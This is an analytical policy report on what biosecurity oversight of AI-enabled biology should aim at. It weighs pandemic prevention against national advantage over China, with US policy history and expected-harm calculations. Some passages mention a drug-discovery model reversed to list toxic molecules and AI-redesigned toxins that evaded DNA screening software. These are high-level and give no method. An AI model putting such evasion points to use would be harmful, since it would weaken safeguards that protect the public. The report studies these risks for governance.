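# Setting the goals and criteria of biosecurity oversight for AI-enabled biology

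## What is overseen, and why the aim has to be chosen first

AI-enabled biology is life-science work in which AI systems predict, design, plan or carry out part of the research. Examples include a virologist asking a chatbot why an experiment failed and a company using a neural network to propose new enzymes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before.

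Governments take an interest because some of this work could also help someone cause an outbreak. They have responded with rules on research funding, on orders for synthetic DNA and, for a while, on the AI models themselves. Arguments over these rules tend to begin with details, such as how large a model must be before its developer has to report it. But nobody can tell whether that threshold is too high or too low without knowing what the reports are supposed to prevent. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues observe in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that developers and policymakers have no broad agreement on which features of a model raise the risk most, or on which risks most deserve the effort. They probably won't agree on the features until they agree on the risks.

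### From a digital design to a physical product

A harmless example is a team that wants a drug for a viral infection. The drug would be a small protein that binds to the surface of the virus and stops it from entering human cells.

The team starts with a general-purpose model, which is trained on broad text and other data and can answer questions and act across many fields, including biology. It can search the literature, suggest which part of the virus to target, write analysis code and draft an experimental plan. With the right supporting software, it can also operate other scientific tools.

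The design itself usually comes from a biological AI model, meaning one trained on biological data such as gene or protein sequences. (Pannu and colleagues also include any other model that can meaningfully manipulate such data.) Some of these models, such as AlphaFold, predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. In early 2020, the structure of the COVID-19 virus's spike protein was published six weeks after the virus's genetic sequence was released. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a prediction model could now produce the structure of a similar protein within hours. Other models generate new designs, including AlphaProteo, which produced binding proteins for seven targets. Chan and colleagues report that these proteins' measured binding was 3 to 300 times as strong as that of proteins from earlier design methods.

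The two kinds of model are becoming less distinct. Chan and colleagues also report that Claude, a general-purpose model, designed new binding proteins on its own and that experiments confirmed them. A rule written only for models trained on biological data could fail to cover such a system.

Both kinds depend on data. Researchers have collected many gene sequences and protein structures, but far less functional data, meaning measurements of what a given sequence does. Pannu and colleagues name this scarcity as a current barrier to more capable models, which is why biological data can itself be an object of oversight.

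So far the drug is a string of letters in a file. The team converts the protein into a DNA sequence and orders the DNA from a company that makes it. The design first becomes a physical molecule at this step, and both Chan and colleagues and the National Academies single it out as a place to put a safeguard. Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before anyone makes the material. Screening is imperfect, partly because a laboratory with a benchtop machine can print DNA without ordering any.

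In the laboratory, the team puts the DNA into cells, which make the protein, and then measures how well the protein binds. The team feeds the results back into the model for another round. Robots can do part of this work, and some automated facilities ("cloud labs") rent out their machines for remote use. SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine designed at the University of Washington, was developed in roughly this way, although with older computational methods. It was the first computationally designed protein medicine to complete a Phase III trial. It is a medical countermeasure, the usual term for a vaccine, drug or diagnostic used against a biological threat.

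The National Academies committee stressed that the bottlenecks between a designed sequence and a working product are far more serious for a virus than for a protein such as an antibody. Chan and colleagues know of no published study that used AI to design a novel human pathogen from end to end and then confirmed it by experiment. The relevant measure for oversight is uplift, the increase in what a person can do with an AI system over what the same person could do without it. Uplift in work done on a computer does not necessarily carry over to laboratory work.

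### Dual use, and the difference between safety and security

Almost every step in that chain is dual use, meaning that the knowledge and tools serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Chan and colleagues describe a drug-discovery model that normally steered away from toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that objective, the model listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. Restrictions can also block beneficial work. The developers of AlphaFold 3 had planned to stop people from using their online service to design certain viral sequences, and as a result vaccine researchers working on mpox could not use it for several weeks.

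A rule therefore has to rely on something other than whether a technology is good or bad, such as who the user is, what the model can do, or how bad the worst outcome would be. In this report, "high-consequence harm" refers to the gravest outcomes, meaning large-scale harm to the public, above all from an agent that spreads from host to host and could cause a pandemic.

Biosafety consists of measures against accidental exposure or release, such as the containment that protects a technician from the virus in a flask. Biosecurity consists of measures against the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological agents, knowledge or tools. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) distinguishes the two terms in much the same way. Worries about AI fall mostly under biosecurity, since the usual fear is that someone will misuse a model. Some fall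 outside it, because a scientist with good intentions could build a design whose dangers nobody foresaw.

Policy often treats the two separately. In August 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, released a draft biosafety policy for comment. The draft, presented in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would replace guidelines that date back nearly 50 years, extend coverage to all biohazards, and loosen the rules for low-risk work.

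### Aim, criterion, instrument and body

Any oversight scheme has four parts, and people who argue about one of them often believe they are arguing about another.

The aim is the outcome that oversight is meant to bring about or prevent. The criterion is a test, derived from the aim, for whether a model, dataset or activity falls under a rule. The instrument is the measure the rule imposes, such as testing before release, synthesis screening, conditions on research funding, or managed access, which means giving users a capability or dataset only after checking their identity and purpose. The body is whoever applies the instrument, such as a ministry, funding agency, university committee or company.

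Two US rules on nearly the same kind of AI model show how much a rule depends on its aim. The October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of large models trained mainly on biological sequences to report them to the Department of Commerce. Pannu and colleagues note that a particular concern of the order was that AI might make it much easier for non-experts to build biological and other weapons. The second rule restricts American investment abroad. Holland & Knight's *Outbound And Down* (2026) explains that this rule also covers AI systems trained primarily on biological sequence data, but only in Chinese or Chinese-owned companies.

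| | Reporting rule (2023 AI order) | Outbound investment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep AI from making weapons easier to build | Keep US money from strengthening a rival state |
| Criterion | Trained mainly on biological sequences, with more than 10²³ computing operations | Trained mainly on biological sequences, at a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, in a Chinese or Chinese-owned company |
| Instrument | Duty to report | Ban on the investment |
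| Body | Department of Commerce | Department of the Treasury |

The reporting rule covered a gene-sequence model trained by an American company with 5 × 10²³ operations, but the investment rule does not. Even if the company used ten times as much computing power, the investment rule wouldn't cover the model, because the company is American. The nationality test clearly has to do with the rules' aims, though the tenfold gap between their thresholds may have little to do with them.

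The gap is wider in a proposal that the Treasury published in October 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*, the proposal would bar Americans from investing in certain foreign ventures involving a range of technologies, including biofuels, ordinary pharmaceutical compounds, some bioinformatics tools and laboratory automation. The Treasury's stated reason is that biotechnology can serve the military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities of a country of concern. Someone whose only aim was to prevent pandemics would have no reason to include biofuels.

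Keeping the parts separate also helps to locate a fault. Suppose a government requires managed access to a model and the restriction achieves nothing. The aim may be sound and the problem may lie in the instrument, because users can turn to a substitute (another tool, dataset or supplier). Open-weight models are the hardest case. Anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters, so the developer cannot check users' identities before giving them access.

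### How US policy reached its present state

The American rules grew out of laboratory science, and AI was added to them late. In 2004 the National Academies published the Fink report, which listed kinds of experiment that deserved review because others could misuse the results. The report was not binding, but most of the seven categories in the US policy of July 2026 already appeared in it, as the virologist Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

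Government policies on "dual-use research of concern" followed in 2012 and 2014. In 2014, the Obama administration also paused some gain-of-function research, which alters an infectious agent in ways that can make it more transmissible or more harmful. The pause applied to influenza, SARS and MERS viruses (Reason, 2025). A framework for reviewing gain-of-function experiments came in 2017.

The October 2023 AI order extended oversight to AI models. Besides imposing the reporting duty, it directed agencies to develop evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and it led to the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Under that framework, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen their orders. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which ended the reporting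 duty. Developers have built genomic models above the old threshold, so the duty would have applied to existing models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the White House replaced the screening framework on November 5, 2026, with a stricter policy due to take full effect in October 2027.

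In May 2024, OSTP issued a single policy covering both dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It gave highest priority to experiments that could make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic, whichever pathogen the researcher started with. It also recommended oversight of computational models that could enable the design of novel biological agents.

This policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, and universities had prepared for it. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research,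 and violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

The replacement is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It supersedes the 2024 policy and the earlier ones. Federal money may no longer go to research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously damage society. Work that might fall under this ban needs a recommendation from a new independent review body, which agencies had 90 days to set up. Agencies had 120 days to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review mechanisms exist.

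CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected immediately, warning that such broad categories will weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. The society wants protection from outbreaks as much as the government does, but it disagrees with the government's criterion.

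Privately funded research remains largely outside oversight. The 2025 order called for a strategy on it within 180 days. In the July 2026 policy, however, the U.S. Government assigned further measures to a working group and acknowledged that stopping all such research would require new legislation. The law firm Jones Day (2026) still described the situation this way in mid-November.

The new White House policy treats AI more lightly than the 2024 policy had recommended. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) identifies the main provision on AI as a group of agencies that will monitor developments where AI meets biology. Purely computational work, including the design of novel biological agents, is still allowed. The prohibitions and reviews apply once a proposal includes plans to make what was designed on the computer. Whatever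 the model can do, computational research loses this exemption only if it involves an "entity of concern," such as an institution on a government list or any laboratory in a listed country.

That exception makes most sense in the context of strategic competition, the rivalry between states for economic, military and technological advantage. Officials who think this way rely on competitive analysis, the systematic comparison of rivals' capabilities, policies, intentions and likely responses. The 2025 order commits the administration to balance preventing catastrophe with "driving global leadership in biotechnology," but does not rank the two goals for cases where they conflict.

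Oversight of AI-enabled biology can be seen as a way to protect people from pandemics and other high-consequence harm, whoever might cause it, or as a way to secure a country's advantage over rival states in what biology can produce.

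## Protection from pandemics as the aim

Much of the case for making pandemic prevention the aim comes from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In 2025, Pannu and colleagues, several of whom work there, advised people who test biological AI models to start with whatever could help cause a pandemic, because a tester with a limited budget cannot check everything a new model might do.

### Why agents that spread come first

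They start from the limited capacity for testing AI models. Evaluations that need people, such as sessions in which experts try to draw harmful answers out of a chatbot, are slow and expensive. Biological models are even harder to test, because the only sure way to find out whether a newly designed sequence works is to make it and try it in a laboratory, which could cause an accident if the design is dangerous. In May 2025, Pannu and colleagues knew of no published outside assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. That December, Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, told a House subcommittee that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was testing language models with their developers, but that biological models had not been tested in the same way.

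In an earlier version of the paper, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues called it an "infeasibly large" challenge to check models for every possible biological accident or misdeed. They thought the attempt would also sacrifice too much knowledge and public-health preparedness. In the 2025 version they call it only "a significant challenge." The softer wording is easier to defend, but it implies that testers should check for the smaller harms eventually, whereas they could drop them for good if the full job were impossible.

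To decide the order, Pannu and colleagues separate agents that spread from agents that don't. A toxin, or a germ that does not pass between people, harms only those who come into contact with it, so the amount released limits the number of victims. They accept that such agents could hurt large groups of people, but call them self-limited. With an agent that spreads, each case can cause more cases. If each one infects two others, a single case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection. An agent that spreads won't necessarily cause a pandemic, because the outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other on average. A pandemic also strains health systems and forces severe containment measures.

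There may be little chance to stop a pandemic once it has begun, so the paper recommends testing models before release. It also recommends restricting very little scientific information, with "a scalpel rather than an ax," partly because any attempt to restrict it is likely to meet practical and legal obstacles.

They conclude that evaluators should look first for capabilities that could make it possible, faster or easier to create transmissible agents that could cause a pandemic in people, or a comparable event in animals, plants or the environment. In the 2024 version they add that this holds regardless of intent, so an accident by a well-meaning researcher matters as much as a planned terrorist attack.

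Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that their order departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which gives more attention to accidents that are common and less serious. That practice suits its aim, which is largely to protect laboratory staff, but it can serve the public poorly. Pannu told the subcommittee that biosafety tiers have put too little weight on harm to society, so some pathogens capable of causing a pandemic sit in the lower tiers. If the aim is to prevent pandemics, such a pathogen belongs in a high tier, even if it so seldom makes healthy technicians seriously ill that a low tier would be reasonable for protecting them.

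### Comparing frequent small harms with a rare large one

Pandemics are worse than other biological harms but much rarer, so it isn't obvious that they deserve more effort. The usual way to compare such harms is to multiply the yearly frequency of each event by the deaths it would cause and add up the results, which gives the expected harm.

Expected deaths per year = (p₁ × C₁) + (p₂ × C₂) + …

Here p is how often an event happens per year, or its yearly probability if it is rare, and C is the number of deaths per event.

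Suppose, purely for illustration, that small biological incidents happen 100 times a year and kill 10 people each, for a total of 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected deaths from such a pandemic are 10,000 a year, ten times as many as from the small incidents, even though almost every year passes without one.

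The pandemic and the small incidents do equal expected harm when the yearly chance of the pandemic is 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. Below that, the small incidents do more.

| Yearly chance of the pandemic (illustrative) | Expected deaths a year | Compared with 1,000 deaths from small incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 100 times as many |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times as many |
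| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | One tenth as many |

Nobody knows the real probability to within a factor of ten. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to estimate part of it, the chance that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic. Without a large contribution from AI, the central estimate is 0.15 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. The expected toll is about 2,000 deaths a year, with a range from 146 to 35,000. Six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed the work, and their median was also about 2,000, with an even wider range. Expected deaths from pandemics exceed the illustrative 1,000 from small incidents at the central estimate, but fall below it at the bottom of the range. Righetti left out attacks by states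 and attacks with agents such as anthrax, which need separate analysis.

An official can sometimes rank the two harms despite this much uncertainty. If the official's best guess could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, ranking pandemics as the larger harm is safe only if that guess is at least ten times the break-even figure. With a best guess of 1 in 1,000, the true figure lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and at the low end pandemics are level with the small incidents. But with a best guess of 1 in 3,000, the true figure could be as low as 1 in 30,000, where the pandemic accounts for only about 330 expected deaths, fewer than the small incidents.

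When the estimated chance of a pandemic is closer to break-even, the harm from a mistake still favors putting pandemics first. Officials who do so when the true chance is 1 in 100,000 would prioritize preventing 100 expected deaths over preventing 1,000, while those who put small incidents first when the true chance is 1 in 100 would prioritize preventing 1,000 over preventing 100,000. Averaging over the possibilities also favors putting pandemics first. Someone who thinks 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely should expect 37,000 deaths a year, well above the 10,000 expected at 1 in 1,000. That average deserves some suspicion, though, because 90 percent of it comes from the highest guess, which may also have the least evidence behind it.

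Besides better probabilities, the argument needs an estimate of how many deaths a year of work would prevent. Budgets should depend on that number, which can differ from how many deaths a hazard causes. If a year of model testing cut the illustrative pandemic risk by 5 percent, it would prevent 500 expected deaths, whereas the same effort would prevent 600 if it stopped 60 percent of the small incidents. Pannu and colleagues offer no such estimate, although pandemics are hard to stop once they have started, which is a reason to think that early effort matters more for them.

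### Smaller attacks and deliberate weapons

A critic can accept the arithmetic and still worry that focusing on pandemics neglects smaller, likelier attacks. According to the National Academies, designing an agent that spreads is more complicated with current AI models than designing a toxic molecule. A tester who puts pandemics first will therefore spend time looking for abilities that most models lack, and will be slower to test a model that could help with a poisoning.

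Pannu and colleagues can answer that they set priorities and exclude nothing, since they say every category of dual-use research on their list warrants assessment. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* page likewise lists two harms to govern "at a minimum": the return of dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, and the creation of new agents that could start pandemics. The Center adds that these are not the only ones.

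In practice, however, an office with money for only ten evaluations will never get to the eleventh risk on its list, so a scheme with this aim probably has to reserve some capacity for lesser harms. The amount depends on how common those harms are. The illustrative figure of 100 incidents a year is high if it refers to deliberate attacks, which Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) describe as extremely rare. They also say that attacks by non-state groups have been basic, such as a cult's poisoning of salad bars with salmonella. If small attacks killed ten people a year instead of 1,000, the break-even chance for the pandemic would fall to 1 in a million.

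*Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026), published in the national-security outlet *War on the Rocks*, objects instead that the US government treats natural pandemics and deliberate weapons as one problem, although they need different defenses. Disease surveillance looks for variants of known pathogens in samples from patients, and would miss an engineered agent that resembles nothing in nature. To catch an attacker early, the government would have to watch DNA orders and equipment sales. Stockpiled drugs may fail against an agent designed to resist them. After an attack, unlike after a natural outbreak, the government also needs to find out who was responsible.

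Nabi accepts that a joint approach was right when natural and man-made agents faced similar evolutionary limits, but thinks AI is removing those limits. On this view, much of the money is misdirected. About $20 billion went to pandemic preparedness in fiscal year 2024, while CAISI later faced a proposed 35 percent cut.

Nabi may well be right about surveillance and stockpiles, but the same point does not apply to rules on AI models, because they cannot stop a virus from jumping from an animal to a farmer. They can reduce the chance that people create a pandemic agent, on purpose or by accident, and a test for the ability to create one works the same way in both cases. Nabi's own proposals include evaluating large biological models before release and enforcing mandatory screening of DNA orders, and Pannu asked Congress for much the same. A government can adopt one aim for its rules on models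 and still pay separately for the different defenses.

Some disagreement remains about when to deal with toxins. Nabi relies heavily on a 2025 study in which AI-redesigned versions of known toxins got past screening software. Toxins do not spread, so a tester who puts pandemics first would deal with them later, but someone who cares most about deliberate attacks has reason to deal with them now.

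### Whether the risk is too speculative

Lentzos and colleagues call the anticipated risk from AI "hypothetical." States and terrorists have found biological weapons hard to make, mainly because handling living organisms takes long practice, and no deliberate use of disease has had a major impact on a conflict. They add that planning exercises often feature worst cases. O'Prey and Teran's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes a later example, in which an extremist group uses AI to engineer a virus that kills 60 million people. They call the scenario plausible, but the exercise cannot show how likely it is, since the organizers wrote it.

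Part of the critique is now out of date. In 2024 Lentzos and colleagues cited British intelligence experts who had rated AI as equivalent to an extremely junior analyst. In December 2025 Pannu cited a test of virology knowledge, including practical know-how, on which some language models scored higher than expert virologists. Nextgov reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter warning lawmakers of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode.

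The point about hands-on skill has held up better. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes the middle position that AI may not transform the risk but could weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge, the skill people normally learn by practice. In 2025, Pannu and colleagues judged that only one of the AI capabilities on their list of concerns was fully real and scientifically validated.

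The historical record cannot settle the matter either. If the chance of an engineered pandemic were 1 in 1,000 every year, fifty years would pass without one about 95 percent of the time. If it were 1 in 10,000, the figure would be 99.5 percent. Fifty years without an engineered pandemic are therefore almost no help in telling which of these rates is true. They are evidence against an annual chance as high as 1 in 20, which would produce such a record only about 8 percent of the time.

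Lentzos and colleagues asked for structured assessments in place of alarm, and Righetti's estimate is one attempt. Adopting the pandemic aim does not require believing that an attack is imminent. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* describes present risks as low and recommends action because both fields are changing quickly. Pannu and colleagues worry about certain capabilities of biological models, but say it would be extremely informative to learn that most models lack them. Repeated negative test results would be a good reason to relax the rules.

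### The cost to medicine

Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI* (2025), object to weighing total risk against total benefit. They argue that policymakers who do this try to limit the worst risks with as little damage to the benefits as possible, and forget that governments can promote the benefits directly. They want public money for work that companies neglect, such as new antibiotics and treatments for very rare diseases. They also want shared safety tests, so that developers don't each have to build their own, and a say for the public in the hard trade-offs.

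None of this conflicts with testing for pandemic capabilities first. Pannu told Congress that the market gives companies too little reason to work on biodefense, and suggested that the government invest in it. But Lu and Lewis expose a weakness in the expected-harm table, which counts deaths from misuse but not deaths from delayed medicines. A rule that prevents 500 expected deaths a year does more harm than good if it also delays medicines that would have saved 600.

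Restrictions could do the most harm to research that protects against pandemics. Someone who can predict how a virus will escape immunity can design a better vaccine or a worse virus. Similarly, Pannu notes that a model that designs harmless viruses to carry gene therapy could also design a more dangerous one. So a narrow rule spares most biologists but will still affect many who work on vaccines against pandemic viruses. This happened to the mpox researchers who lost several weeks because of AlphaFold 3's restrictions. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, describes the same dilemma for policymakers, since overly broad rules could slow biomedical innovation and weak ones could permit catastrophic misuse.

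One reply is that a test need not ban access to data. Pannu proposes secure computing environments in which responsible researchers could still use the most sensitive pathogen data. This works only if researchers can get access quickly. If checking a vaccine team's credentials took months, the restriction could lead to more deaths than it prevented. Another reply is that faster vaccines cannot replace prevention, because they arrive after an outbreak has begun. The 2022 US biodefense strategy set a target of 100 days to develop a vaccine, and an outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold in that time.

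### Narrow scope and American leadership

The Johns Hopkins center presents its narrow scope as good for both innovation and safety. In *AI and biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) wrote that only a narrow set of advanced biological models currently warranted oversight. They suggested, as one starting point, overseeing models trained with very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the threshold for biological models in the 2023 AI order. In testimony a year later, Pannu proposed that CAISI set the boundary by defining the dangerous capabilities and reviewing the list at least every six months. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) stress how closely a model's capabilities depend on its training data, and Pannu likewise wants access limits only for a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data.

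The center's policy brief says "narrowly tailored" measures would promote American innovation and leadership in AI while preventing the creation of pathogens that could cause a global mass-casualty event. In *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) likewise presented the center's comments to the White House as ways to speed up AI-powered biotechnology and remove barriers to it.

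Narrow rules leave most research alone almost by definition, but it is less certain that safety rules actively help innovation. Pannu argues that clear standards give researchers the confidence to pursue ambitious work, and that a federal screening requirement would give compliant DNA suppliers an advantage and help export American standards. Both effects are possible, but the testimony contains little evidence of their size.

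National advantage plays a limited part in the center's proposals. It is a reason to keep the rules narrow, and perhaps a way to win over an administration that cares about leadership, but it is not a criterion for which models the rules cover. The brief does mention adversaries in a proposal for managed access to sensitive US datasets, but the stated purpose even there is to keep them from creating a pathogen that could cause mass casualties worldwide.

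A narrow scope does not always mean lighter rules. The brief asks Congress to extend federal oversight of dual-use research to privately funded work and to research done entirely on computers. The White House policy of July 2026 does not restrict most of that computational research.

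## Advantage over rival states as the aim

The Johns Hopkins researchers treat national advantage mainly as a reason to keep safety rules narrow. *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), makes advantage over China the goal, and much of its case for better safety rules is that they would help achieve it. Congress created the commission in 2021. Its eleven members, including four members of Congress, backed the report unanimously after their team consulted more than 1,800 people.

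### The commission's case

The argument starts from the claim that AI is turning biology into a field of design. A country that masters this field would make better medicines, crops, fuels and materials, and supply its army better. The commission's examples include synthetic blood that needs no refrigeration and custom enzymes that could extract rare earth minerals from mining waste.

According to the commission, China has treated biotechnology as a strategic priority for 20 years, with subsidies, research parks and help for Chinese firms that buy American ones. The commission expects Beijing to use the resulting control over supplies as leverage, as Beijing did in late 2024 when it cut off American access to gallium and germanium, two materials used in semiconductors. In the report's fictional opening scenario, researchers in Shanghai develop a cure for cancer and China withholds it from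 Americans during a crisis over Taiwan.

The commission concluded that the United States had to act within three years of April 2025 or risk a setback from which it might never recover. The claim that the setback could be permanent is the weakest part of the case, and the commission's own examples count against it. China was far behind in semiconductors and then narrowed the gap. The United States neglected military aviation before the First World War but had an enormous advantage in it by the Second. AI may be different, because a country with better models and data can use them to produce still better ones, but the commission offers little evidence for this.

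Its main requests to Congress were:

- a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President, to coordinate agencies on both competition and regulation
- at least $15 billion over five years, intended to draw more private capital into the sector
- treatment of biological data as a strategic resource, with a single entry point for American researchers and tighter controls to keep sensitive data from China
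- simpler routes to market, with exemptions from unnecessary regulation for familiar kinds of product
- limits on American investment in Chinese biotechnology, and on the use of certain Chinese suppliers by companies that work with US security and health agencies

The commission summed up its strategy as making America innovate faster and slowing China down. Most of the list is industrial policy, and a reader could support all of it without a view on which AI models a government should test.

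### What the commission said about misuse and safety

The commission gave misuse and accidents one four-page section of its report. It left most of biodefense to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, so the short treatment does not imply indifference.

The section criticizes the government for relying on moratoria, which stop work abruptly, and on lists of dangerous organisms, which are of little use against hazards not yet listed. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on screening DNA orders. It also does not routinely check whether its rules work, so it doesn't know how much they improve safety or hinder innovation.

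As one solution, the commission suggested a new body, probably in the Department of Commerce. It would look for emerging risks, fund safety technology, enforce the screening of DNA orders, license every high-containment laboratory and run a channel for whistleblowers. The licenses would presumably cover private laboratories, which the White House policy of July 2026 mostly does not cover. An official who wants national advantage can therefore favor strict safety rules.

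In a chapter called "Out-Innovate Our Strategic Competitors," the commission argued that better governance would secure America's technological lead by giving researchers confidence. If that is the main reason for a safety rule, the rule loses its support whenever it slows American companies more than it reassures them. The choice of the Commerce Department raises a similar worry. The commission liked its culture of promoting innovation, but an office with that culture may hesitate to hold back a promising product.

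The commission stated one principle that does not depend on the lead. It wanted the United States to develop biosafety and biosecurity standards with other countries, "including China where prudent," to reduce biological threats from any source.

### Five kinds of lead

The commission's chair and vice chair wrote in their opening letter that the United States was falling behind in key areas. The first chapter credits the country with the global lead "for now," which is compatible with falling behind in some areas.

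| Kind of lead | What the commission reported | What it could set |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific | From 2010 to 2023, the Chinese share of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology rose from 13 to 60 percent, while the US share fell from 45 to 7 percent | Research policy |
| Commercial | The market value of Chinese biotechnology firms grew 100-fold from 2016 to 2021, to $300 billion, second only to that of US firms | Industrial policy |
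| Military | China wants a "world-class military" by 2049, partly through biotechnology | Defense policy, and oversight only where the concern is biological weapons |
| Control of supply chains | In a 2024 survey, 79 percent of US biopharmaceutical companies depended on Chinese contractors for some manufacturing | Industrial policy and pandemic preparedness |
| Power to set standards | The commission wanted US agencies to support international norms for biotechnology | A means for oversight, whatever its aim |

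A scientific or commercial lead over rival states can't set the aim of biosecurity oversight, because it gives an oversight office no reason to restrict anything. An AI model that might help someone make a virus more transmissible is equally dangerous whether American scientists write 7 percent of the most-cited papers or 45 percent, and whatever the market value of Chinese firms. The office can use these leads to estimate what the country would lose from a restriction.

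Supply chains have more to do with safety, because a country that cannot obtain drugs during an outbreak cannot protect its people well. Up to 28 percent of US imports of active pharmaceutical ingredients came from China each year between 2014 and 2022. This dependence is a good reason to build factories and keep stockpiles, but it is not a criterion for deciding which AI models to examine.

The military lead combines two different concerns. Fuel, food and synthetic blood for soldiers are matters of procurement, while a rival's biological weapons program is a biosecurity problem. Asking officials whether they would be content if neither country had the capability can separate the two. For biological weapons they should say yes, since the commission itself wants to keep the American ban on developing and using them. The aim is then to keep everyone from having such weapons, which is the protective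 aim applied to states. An official who wants an advantage in synthetic blood would not be content for both armies to go without it.

The power to set standards looks like the best advantage to aim for, since oversight consists largely of standards, but it is worth having only if the leading country already knows what the standards should achieve. A leading country can write weak standards as easily as strong ones.

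### How a lead could make people safer

The best argument for advantage as an aim is that it would also provide protection. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology says in *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America’s Future?* that biotechnology is the best defense against biological weapons, because a country that masters it can prevent, detect and respond to any biological event. A country that led in drug and vaccine design would probably have medical countermeasures first, and people elsewhere would benefit if it shared them.

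A leading state may also learn of new dangers sooner, because the developer of the most capable model is the first who can discover what it does. That developer is also the only one who can usefully withhold it. In an example from computer security, TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the American company Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it. Withholding a model delays misuse only until someone else offers an equivalent, so a longer lead allows a longer delay.

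Finally, the leading country's standards tend to spread, and the commission would prefer that a democracy set them. It notes that China withheld critical information and samples early in the COVID-19 pandemic. If a dangerous agent escaped from a laboratory, the rest of the world would be better off if it happened in a country that would disclose the escape.

These are good reasons to want a lead in vaccines, outbreak detection and model testing. They are much weaker reasons to want a lead in crops or biofuels. They also depend on the leading state using its advantage to improve safety, when it could use it to get further ahead. Someone persuaded by these reasons would fund the protective technologies first and measure success by how well people are protected.

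The historical evidence that superiority deters attackers is mixed. By the commission's account, the United States has led in biotechnology since the 1970s, yet by 1987 the Soviet Union's weapons program was producing more than 5,000 tons of anthrax a year. American superiority didn't discourage the Soviet Union from making these weapons, though it may have discouraged their use.

### Harm that crosses borders

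A pandemic spreads to other countries no matter who caused it, so a country's safety depends partly on how careful its rivals are. Suppose, for illustration, that risky research in the United States and in China each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people worldwide, and that proper testing would cut the chance in either country to 1 in 4,000. About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, so assume that 4 percent of the deaths would be American.

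| Who tests | Combined yearly chance of a pandemic | Expected deaths a year worldwide | Expected American deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 2 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 800 |
| Only one country | 1.25 in 1,000 | 12,500 | 500 |
| Both countries | 0.5 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 200 |

If only the United States tests, it prevents 7,500 expected deaths a year, 300 of them American. A government that considers only its own citizens therefore counts one twenty-fifth of the benefit. It could reject a testing rule as too expensive for American industry even though the rule would be well worth the cost to the world as a whole.

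Chinese testing prevents 300 expected American deaths, as many as American testing does. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to help Chinese laboratories test well, even by giving away its methods. Officials who think mainly about relative standing may hesitate, because the help would also benefit China.

Relative standing would be a strange sole aim for biosecurity. A pandemic that hurt both countries equally would leave their positions unchanged, so an official with no other aim would have no reason to prevent it. The commission also wants Americans to be healthy, so it relies on a second aim.

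### Whether racing makes accidents likelier

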